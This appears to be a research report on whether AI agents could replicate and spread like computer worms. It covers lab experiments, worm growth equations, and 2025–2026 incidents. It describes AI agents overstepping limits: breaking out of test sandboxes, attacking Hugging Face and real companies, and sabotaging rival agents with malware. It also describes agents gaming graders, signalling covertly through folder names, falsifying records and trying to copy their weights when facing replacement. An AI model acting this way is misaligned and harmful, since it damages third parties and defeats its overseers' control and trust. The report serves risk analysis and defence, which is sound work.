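Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* argues that the weakest point of the demonstration is the unprotected debugging port on these devices. Standard Android keeps the port closed until the owner turns it on, though the article adds that some cheap boxes leave the factory with it open. The test is therefore realistic only for the worst devices on sale.

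Qwen3.6-27B spread through three machines by itself in Palisade's experiment, although it is small by Zhou and Freeman's standard. Hardware may explain why this result differs from the finding that small models cannot yet complete the sequence. Installing a model on a server with a data-centre GPU is a standard, well-documented job, unlike installing one on a TV box. Qwen3.6-27B also had an 80-gigabyte GPU at every step, whereas the TV boxes had at most 4 gigabytes of memory each.

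Zhou and Freeman based their forecast of small replicators by the end of 2026 on how they projected small models would improve on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, rather than on any of these success rates. Infobae treats the result as an order of magnitude rather than a date, which seems sensible, because general ability predicts replication only loosely. In Palisade's tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 6 of 37 attempts and GPT-5.1 in 0 of 85, although both models were released in November 2025.

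### Agents that infect or attack other agents

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested prompt worms on three open-source agent frameworks, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. Their attacker could only put text where an agent might read it. The text made three hops between agents on different frameworks, and nobody had to click on or approve anything after the first message.

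Rewording had weakened the messages in the *AgentWorm* experiment, but Zha and Wang report producing messages that survived summarising. They did not publish detailed success rates, so readers cannot calculate from their paper how far such a worm would spread. They also designed a defence that stops a stranger's text from entering an agent's memory and later directing risky actions. It blocked every attack they had demonstrated.

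Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that, unlike the earlier ones, was not designed to make something spread. Three instances of the same Claude model each had to convert the same program on a shared server into a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others.

All the models Anthropic tested quickly concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their rivals with increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

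Anthropic ran this four-hour test 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. More capable agents weren't consistently gentler, since the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

The malware copied scripts rather than AI models, and the agents already had permission to work on the server, so this was not an escape. But an ordinary office task with conflicting instructions was enough to lead the agents to write self-replicating code, which weakens the assumption that agents do so only when someone asks.

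Anthropic also found that instances of one model tend to act alike. When 30 agents began a software project at the same time, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. In another test, agents that shared a job queue flooded it. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Scattered copies of a replicator might therefore cause damage at the same time without any signal, if they used the same model and had similar instructions.

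Other researchers have tested whether models try to copy themselves under pressure. Palisade cites Meinke and colleagues (2024), who found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. It also cites a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), separate from *AgentWorm*, in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. According to Wiblin, METR concluded in 2026 that models at four AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments there, but were not good enough at key steps to do meaningful damage for now.

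### The conditions of the tests

| Experiment | Who chose the targets | How weak the targets were | What the agents copied | Defenders present | Stealth tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Researchers | Agent already had access | Their own model | No | No |
| Palisade Research | Researchers | One easy flaw each | Qwen copied itself; Claude and GPT copied Qwen | No | No |
| Guan and colleagues | The worm, inside a closed network | At least one planted flaw each | The worm's program; its model too in a separate test | No, only passive logging | No, deliberately left out |
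| Zhou and Freeman | The agent, among eight devices | Open port without a password | A different, smaller model | No | No |
| Zha and Wang | No one; any agent that read the message | Normal functions of three frameworks | Text only | Access controls and a new defence | Not reported |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The agents | Agents already had access | Scripts only | Rival agents | No, though agents disguised their code |

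Only the Claude agents in Anthropic's August test faced opponents that fought back, and those opponents were other instances of the same model. No experiment tested a replicating agent against a human security team, so the sceptics' prediction in Live Science that moving a large model would create suspicious traffic is plausible but untested.

### What the results mean for the four views

Palisade's chain is the best evidence for a sudden compromise, because a copy that can take over a new machine in under an hour could spread faster than many security teams can respond. But that speed depended on a supply of vulnerable servers with powerful GPUs, and the experiment doesn't show how many of these exist on the internet. The Toronto worm, which had to find its own targets and work out how to attack them, took days to spread through a network smaller than those of many schools. Neither experiment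 can show whether an agent would spread faster than active defenders could contain it.

Zhou and Freeman's results fit gradual erosion better than sudden takeover. Their agents were slow and often failed, but they could adapt to varied hardware, and later generations did better than the first. Gradual erosion depends on agents replacing the copies that people delete, but no experiment has reported deleting copies while the agent was spreading. The Toronto runs also lasted only a week, while the erosion argument is about months and years. Researchers could test replacement fairly cheaply by resetting, say, three of the 33 machines every day and seeing whether the worm retook them.

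When Palisade gave Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 the same task and tools, the success rate rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6. This is the most relevant result for a slow build-up with a sudden break, because a population of weak agents could become much more dangerous within days if it could switch to a stronger model. However, nobody has upgraded the model in an outbreak already under way, and none of the tests examined whether agents could lie dormant for months and then act together.

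The experiments also fit the view that human attackers are the main risk. People gave the instructions in every test of spread between machines, and for the Toronto worm they also built the elaborate software that made a small model effective. Anthropic's August test is a partial exception, because its agents turned to malware without being told to. Laboratory experiments can't measure how often criminals would want an agent like this, because that depends on whether it earns them more than the simpler tools they already have.

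## How growth and removal rates set the pace, tested on past worms and botnets

The laboratory experiments measured how quickly an agent can copy itself, but defenders did not remove the copies in any of them. The course of an outbreak depends on both the copying rate and the removal rate. The same is true of diseases, and computer scientists have applied epidemiologists' equations to malicious software since the early 1990s.

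### The growth equation

Suppose an agent can get into N machines and has infected I of them so far. While nearly all its targets are still clean, each infected machine infects β (beta) others per day. Meanwhile, defenders clean or disconnect a share δ (delta) of the infected machines each day. The number of infected machines then changes at this rate:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − δI

The left side is the change in I per day. On the right, βI is the number of new infections there would be per day if every target were clean. The bracket reduces this number as the outbreak spreads, because more attempts hit machines that are already infected. The last term, δI, is the number of machines removed per day.

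At the start, the bracket is almost 1 and the number of infected machines grows by about (β − δ)I per day, so the outbreak grows only if β is greater than δ. An infected machine lasts 1/δ days on average and infects β/δ others in that time, so each must infect more than one other for the outbreak to grow. Infections then rise until new ones only just replace those removed, which happens when dI/dt is zero and I = N(1 − δ/β).

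Among a million home routers, with β at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the number infected doubles every 3.5 days at first and levels off at about 667,000. If defenders double δ to 0.2, the number infected doubles every 6.9 days at first and levels off at about 333,000. If they raise δ to 0.35, the outbreak halves every two weeks until it is gone.

Close to the threshold, a modest improvement in the agent makes a large difference. With β at 0.11 and δ still at 0.1, one copy grows to 45,000 in about three years, and the total levels off at 91,000. If the copies then switch to a better AI model that doubles β to 0.22, there are 490,000 about a month later. The same equation can therefore produce years of slow erosion followed by a rapid break, although a month would still give organised defenders time to respond.

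The equation describes averages, but the descendants of a single copy can die out by chance even above the threshold. If infections and removals happen at random, the probability that they eventually do is δ/β, which is one in three for the first router example but 10 in 11 when β is 0.11. Segerie's argument that a single surviving copy could restart the spread is therefore weak for an agent that barely sustains itself, although a hundred survivors would almost certainly restart it.

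Another assumption is that a cleaned machine can be infected again, which is realistic for a TV box that keeps its factory password. A patched machine is no longer vulnerable, so N falls and the outbreak can die out. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) left out removal when fitting this equation to the Code Red worm, which spread too fast for removal to matter much on the first day.

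### From doubling times to removal times

If nobody removes any copies, β equals ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the doubling time. To stop the growth, defenders must make δ larger than β, which means the average machine must stay infected for less than the doubling time divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times.

The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a simulator that Palisade's researchers built from the copying times and success rates they measured. With unlimited targets, the simulated Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. At that pace, one copy would become two million in about 18 hours. An agent that doubled once a day would take about 21 days to reach two million. To stop the growth, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about 1.3 hours at the faster pace and 1.4 days at the slower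 one.

All these figures are for an unlimited supply of targets. If only two million machines were vulnerable, the faster agent would have taken over half of them after 18 hours and 99 per cent after 24. Palisade calls its result an upper limit, because conditions in its tests favoured the agents. The simulation also assumes that every copy performs as well as Opus, although the copies in those tests ran a weaker Qwen model.

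Defenders need to bring down the average removal time, and a few neglected machines can keep it high. For example, a company might clean half its infected machines in ten minutes and find the rest a week later. Its average removal time would be about three and a half days, so an agent that doubled daily would still spread there.

By the same arithmetic, a model split across TV boxes would be hard to sustain. If the doubling time were the 71 to 150 hours that Anthropic estimated for setting up its larger model on a new host, each working copy would have to last 4 to 9 days on average. If a copy needs all 15 of its boxes to work, the average box would have to stay infected and switched on for about 2 to 4.5 months. That is plausible for a forgotten box that stays plugged in, but not for one that a family unplugs at night.

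### What an adaptive agent changes

For a worm that uses one flaw, N is the number of machines with that flaw, and a patch can bring N close to zero. For an agent, N includes every machine it can find a way into. Suppose ten flaws are each present in 5 per cent of machines, independently of one another. An agent that can use all ten has a way into 40 per cent of the machines. If everyone patches one flaw, that falls only to 37 per cent.

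Experiments support this. Palisade Research tested its agents on four classes of flaw in web applications. In the Toronto experiment, Guan and colleagues tested their worm against catalogued software flaws and against general weaknesses, such as badly set permissions and poor passwords, which a manufacturer cannot patch. Averaged over the target machines, the worm succeeded 55 per cent of the time against the general weaknesses and 52 per cent against the software flaws.

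The difference from older worms is one of degree, since some of those also spread by several methods. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, spread in at least five ways, including through back doors left by another worm. But as Guan and colleagues point out, each of those worms had a fixed set of methods, and patching against that set has so far been enough to interrupt the spread.

An agent that reads about new flaws can add them to its set after release, so N depends on how quickly people patch in general. If one new flaw a month affects 5 per cent of machines and owners take three months to patch it, about 14 per cent of machines are open at any time. If they take a week, the average is about 1 per cent. Many owners take much longer than a week. In 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

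An agent that adapts to each machine has to study it first, which takes time and lowers β. Adapting may also lower δ if the agent notices a security tool and avoids it, or raise δ if its long series of failed attempts alerts somebody.

An attacker can avoid this trade-off with a single exploit that works on widely used software, gives the attacker high privileges and needs no action from the user, because it raises N and β together. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* calls these "elite exploits" and identifies them as the main bottleneck for AI-enabled worms. GovAI's risk model and a 2025 pilot survey of experts suggest that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, data-damaging worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. The survey predates the release of Claude Mythos, which, according to The Decoder,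 is already finding thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, so elite exploits may now be less of a bottleneck.

### Worms that spread within hours

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released the first worm to cause widespread disruption. Within a day it had infected several thousand computers, about a tenth of those on the internet. It sometimes reinfected machines that already had a copy, and the accumulating copies slowed them drastically. These extra copies don't add to I in the equation, but they made the worm more conspicuous.

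Code Red shows how much the pace of spread depends on β. It attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, less than a month after the flaw became public. In the first version, a programming mistake made every copy try the same series of addresses, so new copies were almost useless and infections grew linearly. A corrected version appeared on 19 July. At first, each server it infected found about 1.8 others an hour, according to Staniford and colleagues, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. It had reached most of the vulnerable servers by midnight UTC, when it stopped spreading by design.

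A few machines with wrong clocks kept the worm alive until 1 August, when its code allowed copies to spread again. It returned with β at about 0.7 an hour. Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half the servers in the intervening 11 days, but the worm still doubled about once an hour.

Patching lowered β as well as N because Code Red chose its targets at random. With half as many vulnerable servers, each guess was half as likely to find one. Staniford and colleagues simulated a similar worm that tried 10 addresses a second, with 300,000 machines vulnerable to it. If defenders removed each infected machine after a day on average, they would have to patch more than 98 per cent of the vulnerable machines, leaving fewer than about 5,000, for such a worm to die out. An agent that works out where its targets are wastes fewer attempts, so partial patching would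 probably slow it less.

Staniford and colleagues also estimated how much faster a worm could spread. A worm spends most of its time on early growth, since going from one copy to 10,000 takes 13 of the 21 doublings needed to reach two million. A worm that started with a list of targets could skip much of that. In their simulation, a worm that also coordinated its search infected nearly all of the 300,000 machines in about 15 minutes. They argued that a worm with a complete list might need less than 30 seconds.

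The Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003, six months after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it exploited. The measured number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within about ten minutes, Slammer had infected at least 75,000 machines, more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones. To stop that growth, defenders would have had to remove each copy within 12 seconds on average. Slammer slowed down because it saturated the network connections it needed to spread and then ran out of targets.

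WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in May 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It would have done more damage if a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, hadn't registered a web address he found in its code. Most copies checked that address and shut down if they got an answer, so one person could stop most of them at once. Agents that rewrite their own files might not share a weakness like that, although agents that use the same company's model would.

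None of these later worms died out completely. Code Red came back every month, gaining strength each time for reasons that Staniford and colleagues could not explain. Slammer and altered versions of WannaCry were still attacking machines years after their outbreaks. The explosive phase lasted hours or days, but infections continued at a lower level long afterward on machines that nobody patched.

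### Infections that lasted for years

Staniford and colleagues thought a patient attacker might prefer a worm that spread by what they called contagion. Instead of searching for targets, it would wait for other computers to connect to its host in the normal way and infect them during the connection, so defenders would see hardly any unusual traffic. To estimate its reach, they looked at records from November 2001 for KaZaA, a then-popular file-sharing program. That month, 5,800 computers at one university exchanged files with about 9 million distinct addresses elsewhere. If one flaw worked against every copy of the program, a worm that began on the university's computers could have reached about 9 million machines in a month without making any suspicious connections.

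Their slow worm was therefore slow only by comparison with Code Red. An attacker can combine a low profile with a large N, as long as the victims' own activity spreads the infection. They also noted that a worm's author could send new attack methods to old copies. Even a few thousand surviving copies would then serve as a prepared list of starting points, which is one reason a small leftover population matters.

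Conficker is the best example of long survival. It began to spread in November 2008, weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, and infected millions of Windows computers. Early in 2009, companies and researchers worked together to block the web addresses through which its operators could send commands, and the operators later abandoned it. In 2015, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten of Delft University of Technology reported that nearly a million machines were still infected. They found no visible effect from national clean-up campaigns. The number of infected machines fell more slowly than the number of computers running Windows XP.

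If Conficker fell from, say, six million machines to one million in five years, the net decline was about 30 per cent a year. If an agent were removed that slowly, each copy could take months to infect another machine and the number of copies could still grow.

Mirai, the 2016 botnet of cameras and routers, came close to the steady level that the equation predicts. According to a 2017 study co-written by Michael Bailey, it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling about every 75 minutes at first, and then settled at between 200,000 and 300,000. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the device was soon reinfected. In late November the total rose to about 600,000 after a person, not the worm itself, increased N by adding a new way into home routers.

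People can also misjudge N. Bailey told Engadget that, before Mirai, "we thought those devices weren't useful to an adversary". Home routers gave many cheap devices some protection by blocking direct connections from outside. The operators of Kimwolf got around this by entering through proxy services already running inside people's homes, which raised N to at least two million.

The infections that lasted longest did not do the most damage. The harm depended mainly on what the code did and whose machines it reached. Conficker was enormous, but its operators did comparatively little with it. NotPetya spread for a matter of days and caused over $10 billion in damage because its purpose was to destroy data. This comparison is somewhat biased against slow infections, since nobody can add up all the fraud and stolen passwords that pass through a botnet over several years. Still, it suggests that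 persistent copies erode security only if they also do something harmful on the machines they hold.

### Hubs and the threshold for spread

The growth equation treats every machine as equally connected, but real networks have hubs. In one office, each of 1,000 laptops connects to four others. In another, 990 laptops each connect to two of ten servers, so each server has 198 laptops. Machines in both offices average about four connections. Suppose an infected machine passes the infection along each connection an average of 0.06 times before somebody cleans it.

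In the first office, each infected laptop infects 0.24 others and the outbreak dies out. In the second, an infected laptop infects only 0.12 servers, but an infected server infects almost 12 laptops. Each infected laptop therefore leads to about 1.4 more, and the outbreak grows. Protecting the ten servers would stop it, even without protecting the laptops.

Yang Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave a general rule in 2003. An infection can persist if its rate of spread per connection, divided by the removal rate, is greater than 1/λ. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table of which machines connect to which, and measures how strongly the connections multiply an infection. Its value is 4 in the first office and about 20 in the second, so an infection about one fifth as contagious can survive in the second.

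The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani had reached a more extreme result in 2001. In an idealised, infinitely large network where a few hubs have vast numbers of connections, the threshold falls to zero, so even the weakest infection can persist. Staniford and colleagues thought the paper confused the internet's physical wiring with the way email and web pages connect people, but found its general approach useful. In the KaZaA records, most outside computers had contacted only one or two at the university, while a few had contacted very many. The university's own computers did not show this pattern, so the records don't show whether the result applied.

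A more recent worm, Shai-Hulud, used a different kind of hub. In September 2025 it spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole the developer's login details and used them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 affected packages. Far fewer developers publish on npm than there are TV boxes in the world, but a single popular package can end up on many machines.

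The hub also made removal easier. Since everyone downloads packages from npm, its owner, GitHub, could take down the infected ones centrally, which no one could do for Conficker. But taking down a package does not cancel the passwords and keys that a worm has already stolen. In November, a modified version of Shai-Hulud spread and exposed stolen secrets in more than 25,000 code repositories.

### How far old worms are a guide to agents

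The table below converts doubling times into the two quantities that matter to defenders. The figures assume unlimited targets, so they overstate what the real worms could have done.

| Case | Doubling time | From one copy to two million | Average removal time needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, first minute | 8.5 seconds | 3 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 23 minutes | 8 hours | 33 minutes |
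| Opus in Palisade's simulator | 53 minutes | 18 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Mirai, first hours | 75 minutes | 26 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Agent that doubles daily | 1 day | 21 days | 1.4 days |
| Agent that doubles every three days | 3 days | 63 days | 4.3 days |

Even at the upper limit from Palisade's simulator, agents would spread more slowly than a worm did in 2001. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic also expects a network of AI-infected household devices to grow more slowly than some conventional malware. Agents would probably remain slower as long as they had to copy a model to each machine. The Slammer worm fit in a single 404-byte packet, and the weights that Palisade's agent copied were about 300 million times larger.

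The new risk from agents is therefore that they might find new kinds of targets on their own, rather than that they might spread faster. The old worms were fast, but each could attack only a limited set of machines, and people could shrink that set with patches and filters. Conficker and Mirai gained new targets after their release only because people rewrote them, which took days or weeks each time. If agents can do that work themselves, past outbreaks are a poor guide to how long a new one would keep finding targets. They are still a good guide to removal, because owners will be just as slow to clean a neglected device when it is infected by an AI agent.

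It is also uncertain whether agents would spread exponentially. The Toronto worm made about 20 copies in a week, and its growth was at first roughly linear. At that pace, it would reach two million copies in about a month if growth were exponential, doubling every 1.6 days, but would take almost 1,900 years if it kept adding three copies a day. Neither extrapolation is sensible, but the gap between them shows that a week on a small network is too little evidence to predict long-term growth.

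Code Red's first version grew linearly because its copies duplicated one another's work, and correcting one mistake made the growth exponential. The growth of self-propagating agents might also be slowed if copies compete for the same few processors or keep attacking the same machines. Researchers could test this by running the Toronto worm on networks of 30, 300 and 3,000 machines, letting it use only the computing power of the machines it takes over, and measuring whether the number of new copies per day rises with the number already running.

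Attackers could also combine the two kinds of program. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which conventional code handles routine work and an AI model takes over when something unexpected happens. A few agents on good hardware could look for new ways in, while small programs without AI use those methods to spread. Such a hybrid could have a conventional worm's β and an agent's N, but it would depend on a few agents that defenders could disconnect.

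## What AI agents did to real systems in 2025 and 2026

AI agents broke into the systems of real companies in 2025 and 2026. Criminals and spies sent some of them, and others went beyond their instructions while trying to pass a test. This section describes the test cases first because only they can show what agents do when nobody has chosen the victim.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and an internal research model trained for persistence and teamwork. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw, which it must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend them to contact one another.

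Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. They started with an internal library of software packages that the sandboxes shared, one of the few things they could reach. Agents could create folders there and read the names of each other's folders, so they began writing messages to one another in the folder names.

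METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the research group Redwood Research, is the fullest account of what followed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, on the night of 8 July, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran the internal research model.

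METR found that the agents had gone to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how they would be graded. Hugging Face had believed that they came to steal the test's solutions. The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate any flag, but they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

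The agents organised themselves. The one that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid conflicts, though they still clashed at times. Some persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but might help the rest.

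On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 04:38 UTC the next day, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. Within 13 hours they had administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers). By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 production workers (data-processing units) and downloaded four private code repositories.

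METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack, although agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and they tended to help their peers anyway.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators METR identified. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. The remaining agents kept reaching further into Hugging Face's systems until the company locked them out on 13 July.

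### The days between attack and disclosure

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several signals taken together revealed the break-in. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company says would usually take days. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so the company ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

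The intrusion lasted about 58 hours, from the first leaked data to the last action that Hugging Face recovered. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible or which model they used.

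OpenAI took longer to notice. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led its staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then, nine days had passed since the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

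OpenAI could have intervened much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 12 May an agent left a note in the package library asking other agents for a file. By 26 May agents had used the library to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

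On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the library and took it offline. Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff then rebuilt the library and closed the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. About eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation in May and the discovery of OpenAI's role.

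### Persistence without copying

Neither OpenAI nor METR describes these agents copying themselves. OpenAI launched the agents and supplied the computing power for their models. The software they installed at Hugging Face was a small script that fetched their commands. Hugging Face also reported "self-migrating" control channels on public services. These can make an intruder harder to block, but they fall well short of being working copies of an agent.

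In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) asked how the case differed from the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. He was making a point about prosecution, for which the comparison is reasonable. The cases differ technically because the Morris worm copied itself and would have continued even if its author had switched off his own computer, while OpenAI's agents would have stopped once OpenAI shut down the models.

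Even so, their methods outlasted individual agents. OpenAI erased the old messages when it rebuilt the package library in early July, but agents running the research model soon found a new way to leave notes. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the earlier board and the unintended internet access were available. Successful cheating had sometimes earned reward in training, which made it more likely to recur, and rebuilding the library could not undo that training.

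Then on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the library, and used them to regain administrator access. The leftover files were enough for any capable agent that found them, so no hidden program had to survive. People who expect security to erode gradually have described stolen keys outlasting a clean-up in much the same way.

Removing the model was also slow. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Six days later they found another version still running with little traffic. Searching thousands of other people's machines would be far harder than searching the company's own hardware.

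The investigations leave some doubt about the agents' motives and the details of their teamwork. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's systems. METR's team had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small-scale falsified records of what an agent had done. The break-in is better established, since Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

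### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's four incidents were smaller. They took place in seven test runs, each with a single agent and 10 to 34 hours of active work. The agents could reach outside systems because a configuration error had left the supposed simulations connected to the real internet.

In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use credentials for payment services and to find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the agent used to enter a security company's database.

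Mythos 5 therefore obtained, without help, two of the things a replicator needs: an account with an outside service and code running on strangers' machines. It failed to get a third, money. The package was not a copy of the agent, and it reached new systems because they downloaded it.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The company was attacked in four runs of the same test.

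An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations, then stopped when it identified them as real. Its stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. In the oldest case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems when it could not abandon its task.

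Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

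In a re-creation of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because this time the models were right to believe they were in a simulation.

None of the four models tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal what it had done, so stealth does not explain Anthropic's delay in finding the January case. One of the monitors Anthropic has since tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

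Britain's AI Security Institute has reported a separate incident from its testing of Mythos 5, in an account that covers 122 runs with live internet access. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

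### Agents that people directed

In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about 30 targets. The model at times made several requests a second, but it also claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days blocking accounts and tracing the rest of the campaign.

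The hackers were easier to catch because they sent their instructions through a commercial model. Its provider could see activity across all 30 targets, not just the one network visible to each victim. If the hackers had used an open-weight model on their own servers, no provider could have noticed them.

In another case, which Anthropic reported in August 2025, one criminal used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, choose which data to steal and write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. This was ordinary extortion, but it would previously have taken a team.

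In Operation Snowball, attackers spent more than two weeks inside a European telecom company's network. People were also behind the Carbonato botnet and the ARTEX campaigns, the subject of an FBI alert on 13 November 2026. Google found an automated exploit pipeline, which is closer to Bailey's prediction that AI would take over programmers' work than to an agent that spreads by itself.

### Stolen access to AI models

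An API-based replicator would need accounts that someone else pays for, and criminals already trade in these. In 2024 the security firm Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud logins to run commercial models at the victims' expense. Sysdig calculated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. In early 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a group that had used Microsoft customers' exposed credentials to get into the company's AI services and then resold the access.

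A theft of $46,000 a day in model time could support about 1,900 copies of a replicator, if each copy used a dollar's worth an hour. But spending at that rate shows up on the victim's bill, and the supply ends as soon as the victim cancels the login. An agent would last longer by taking a little from many accounts.

Agents could also use models that people run on their own machines and leave open to the internet. In October 2026 an agent was reported to be searching for exposed models to hijack. If such an agent could switch to a new model whenever it lost the old one, it would no longer depend on a single provider. An agent that searches for models under an operator's direction has only part of this ability, because the operator can still supply whatever it fails to find.

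### Speed, duration and discovery

The table compares the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic with the 2025 espionage campaign.

| Case | Speed of entry | Duration | Systems affected | How people noticed | Self-copying without direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11.5 hours from first leaked data to first command; under 13 more to administrator access | About 58 hours | 41 production workers and several clusters | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | None reported |
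| Claude Mythos 5 | Within one run | One run of 10 to 34 hours | 15 installed the package; one company's database | Anthropic's search of transcripts | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Within each run | Four runs of 10 to 34 hours | One company | Anthropic's search of transcripts | No |
| Anthropic's internal model | Within one run | One run of 10 to 34 hours | Accounts of unrelated organisations | Anthropic's search of transcripts | No |
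| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Within one run | One run of 10 to 34 hours | Outside organisations | A further check of transcripts, about seven months later | No |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Several requests a second at times | Anthropic blocked accounts over about ten days | About 30 targets, few breached | Anthropic's monitoring of its accounts | No; people directed it |

AI agents can break into a system quickly and still go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's agents went from a first command to administrator access in half a day, but OpenAI took more than a week to learn about it. Anthropic's agents finished their attacks within a day or two, and one attack went undiscovered for about seven months. These delays came more from people not looking in the right place, or not understanding what they saw, than from the agents' skill at hiding.

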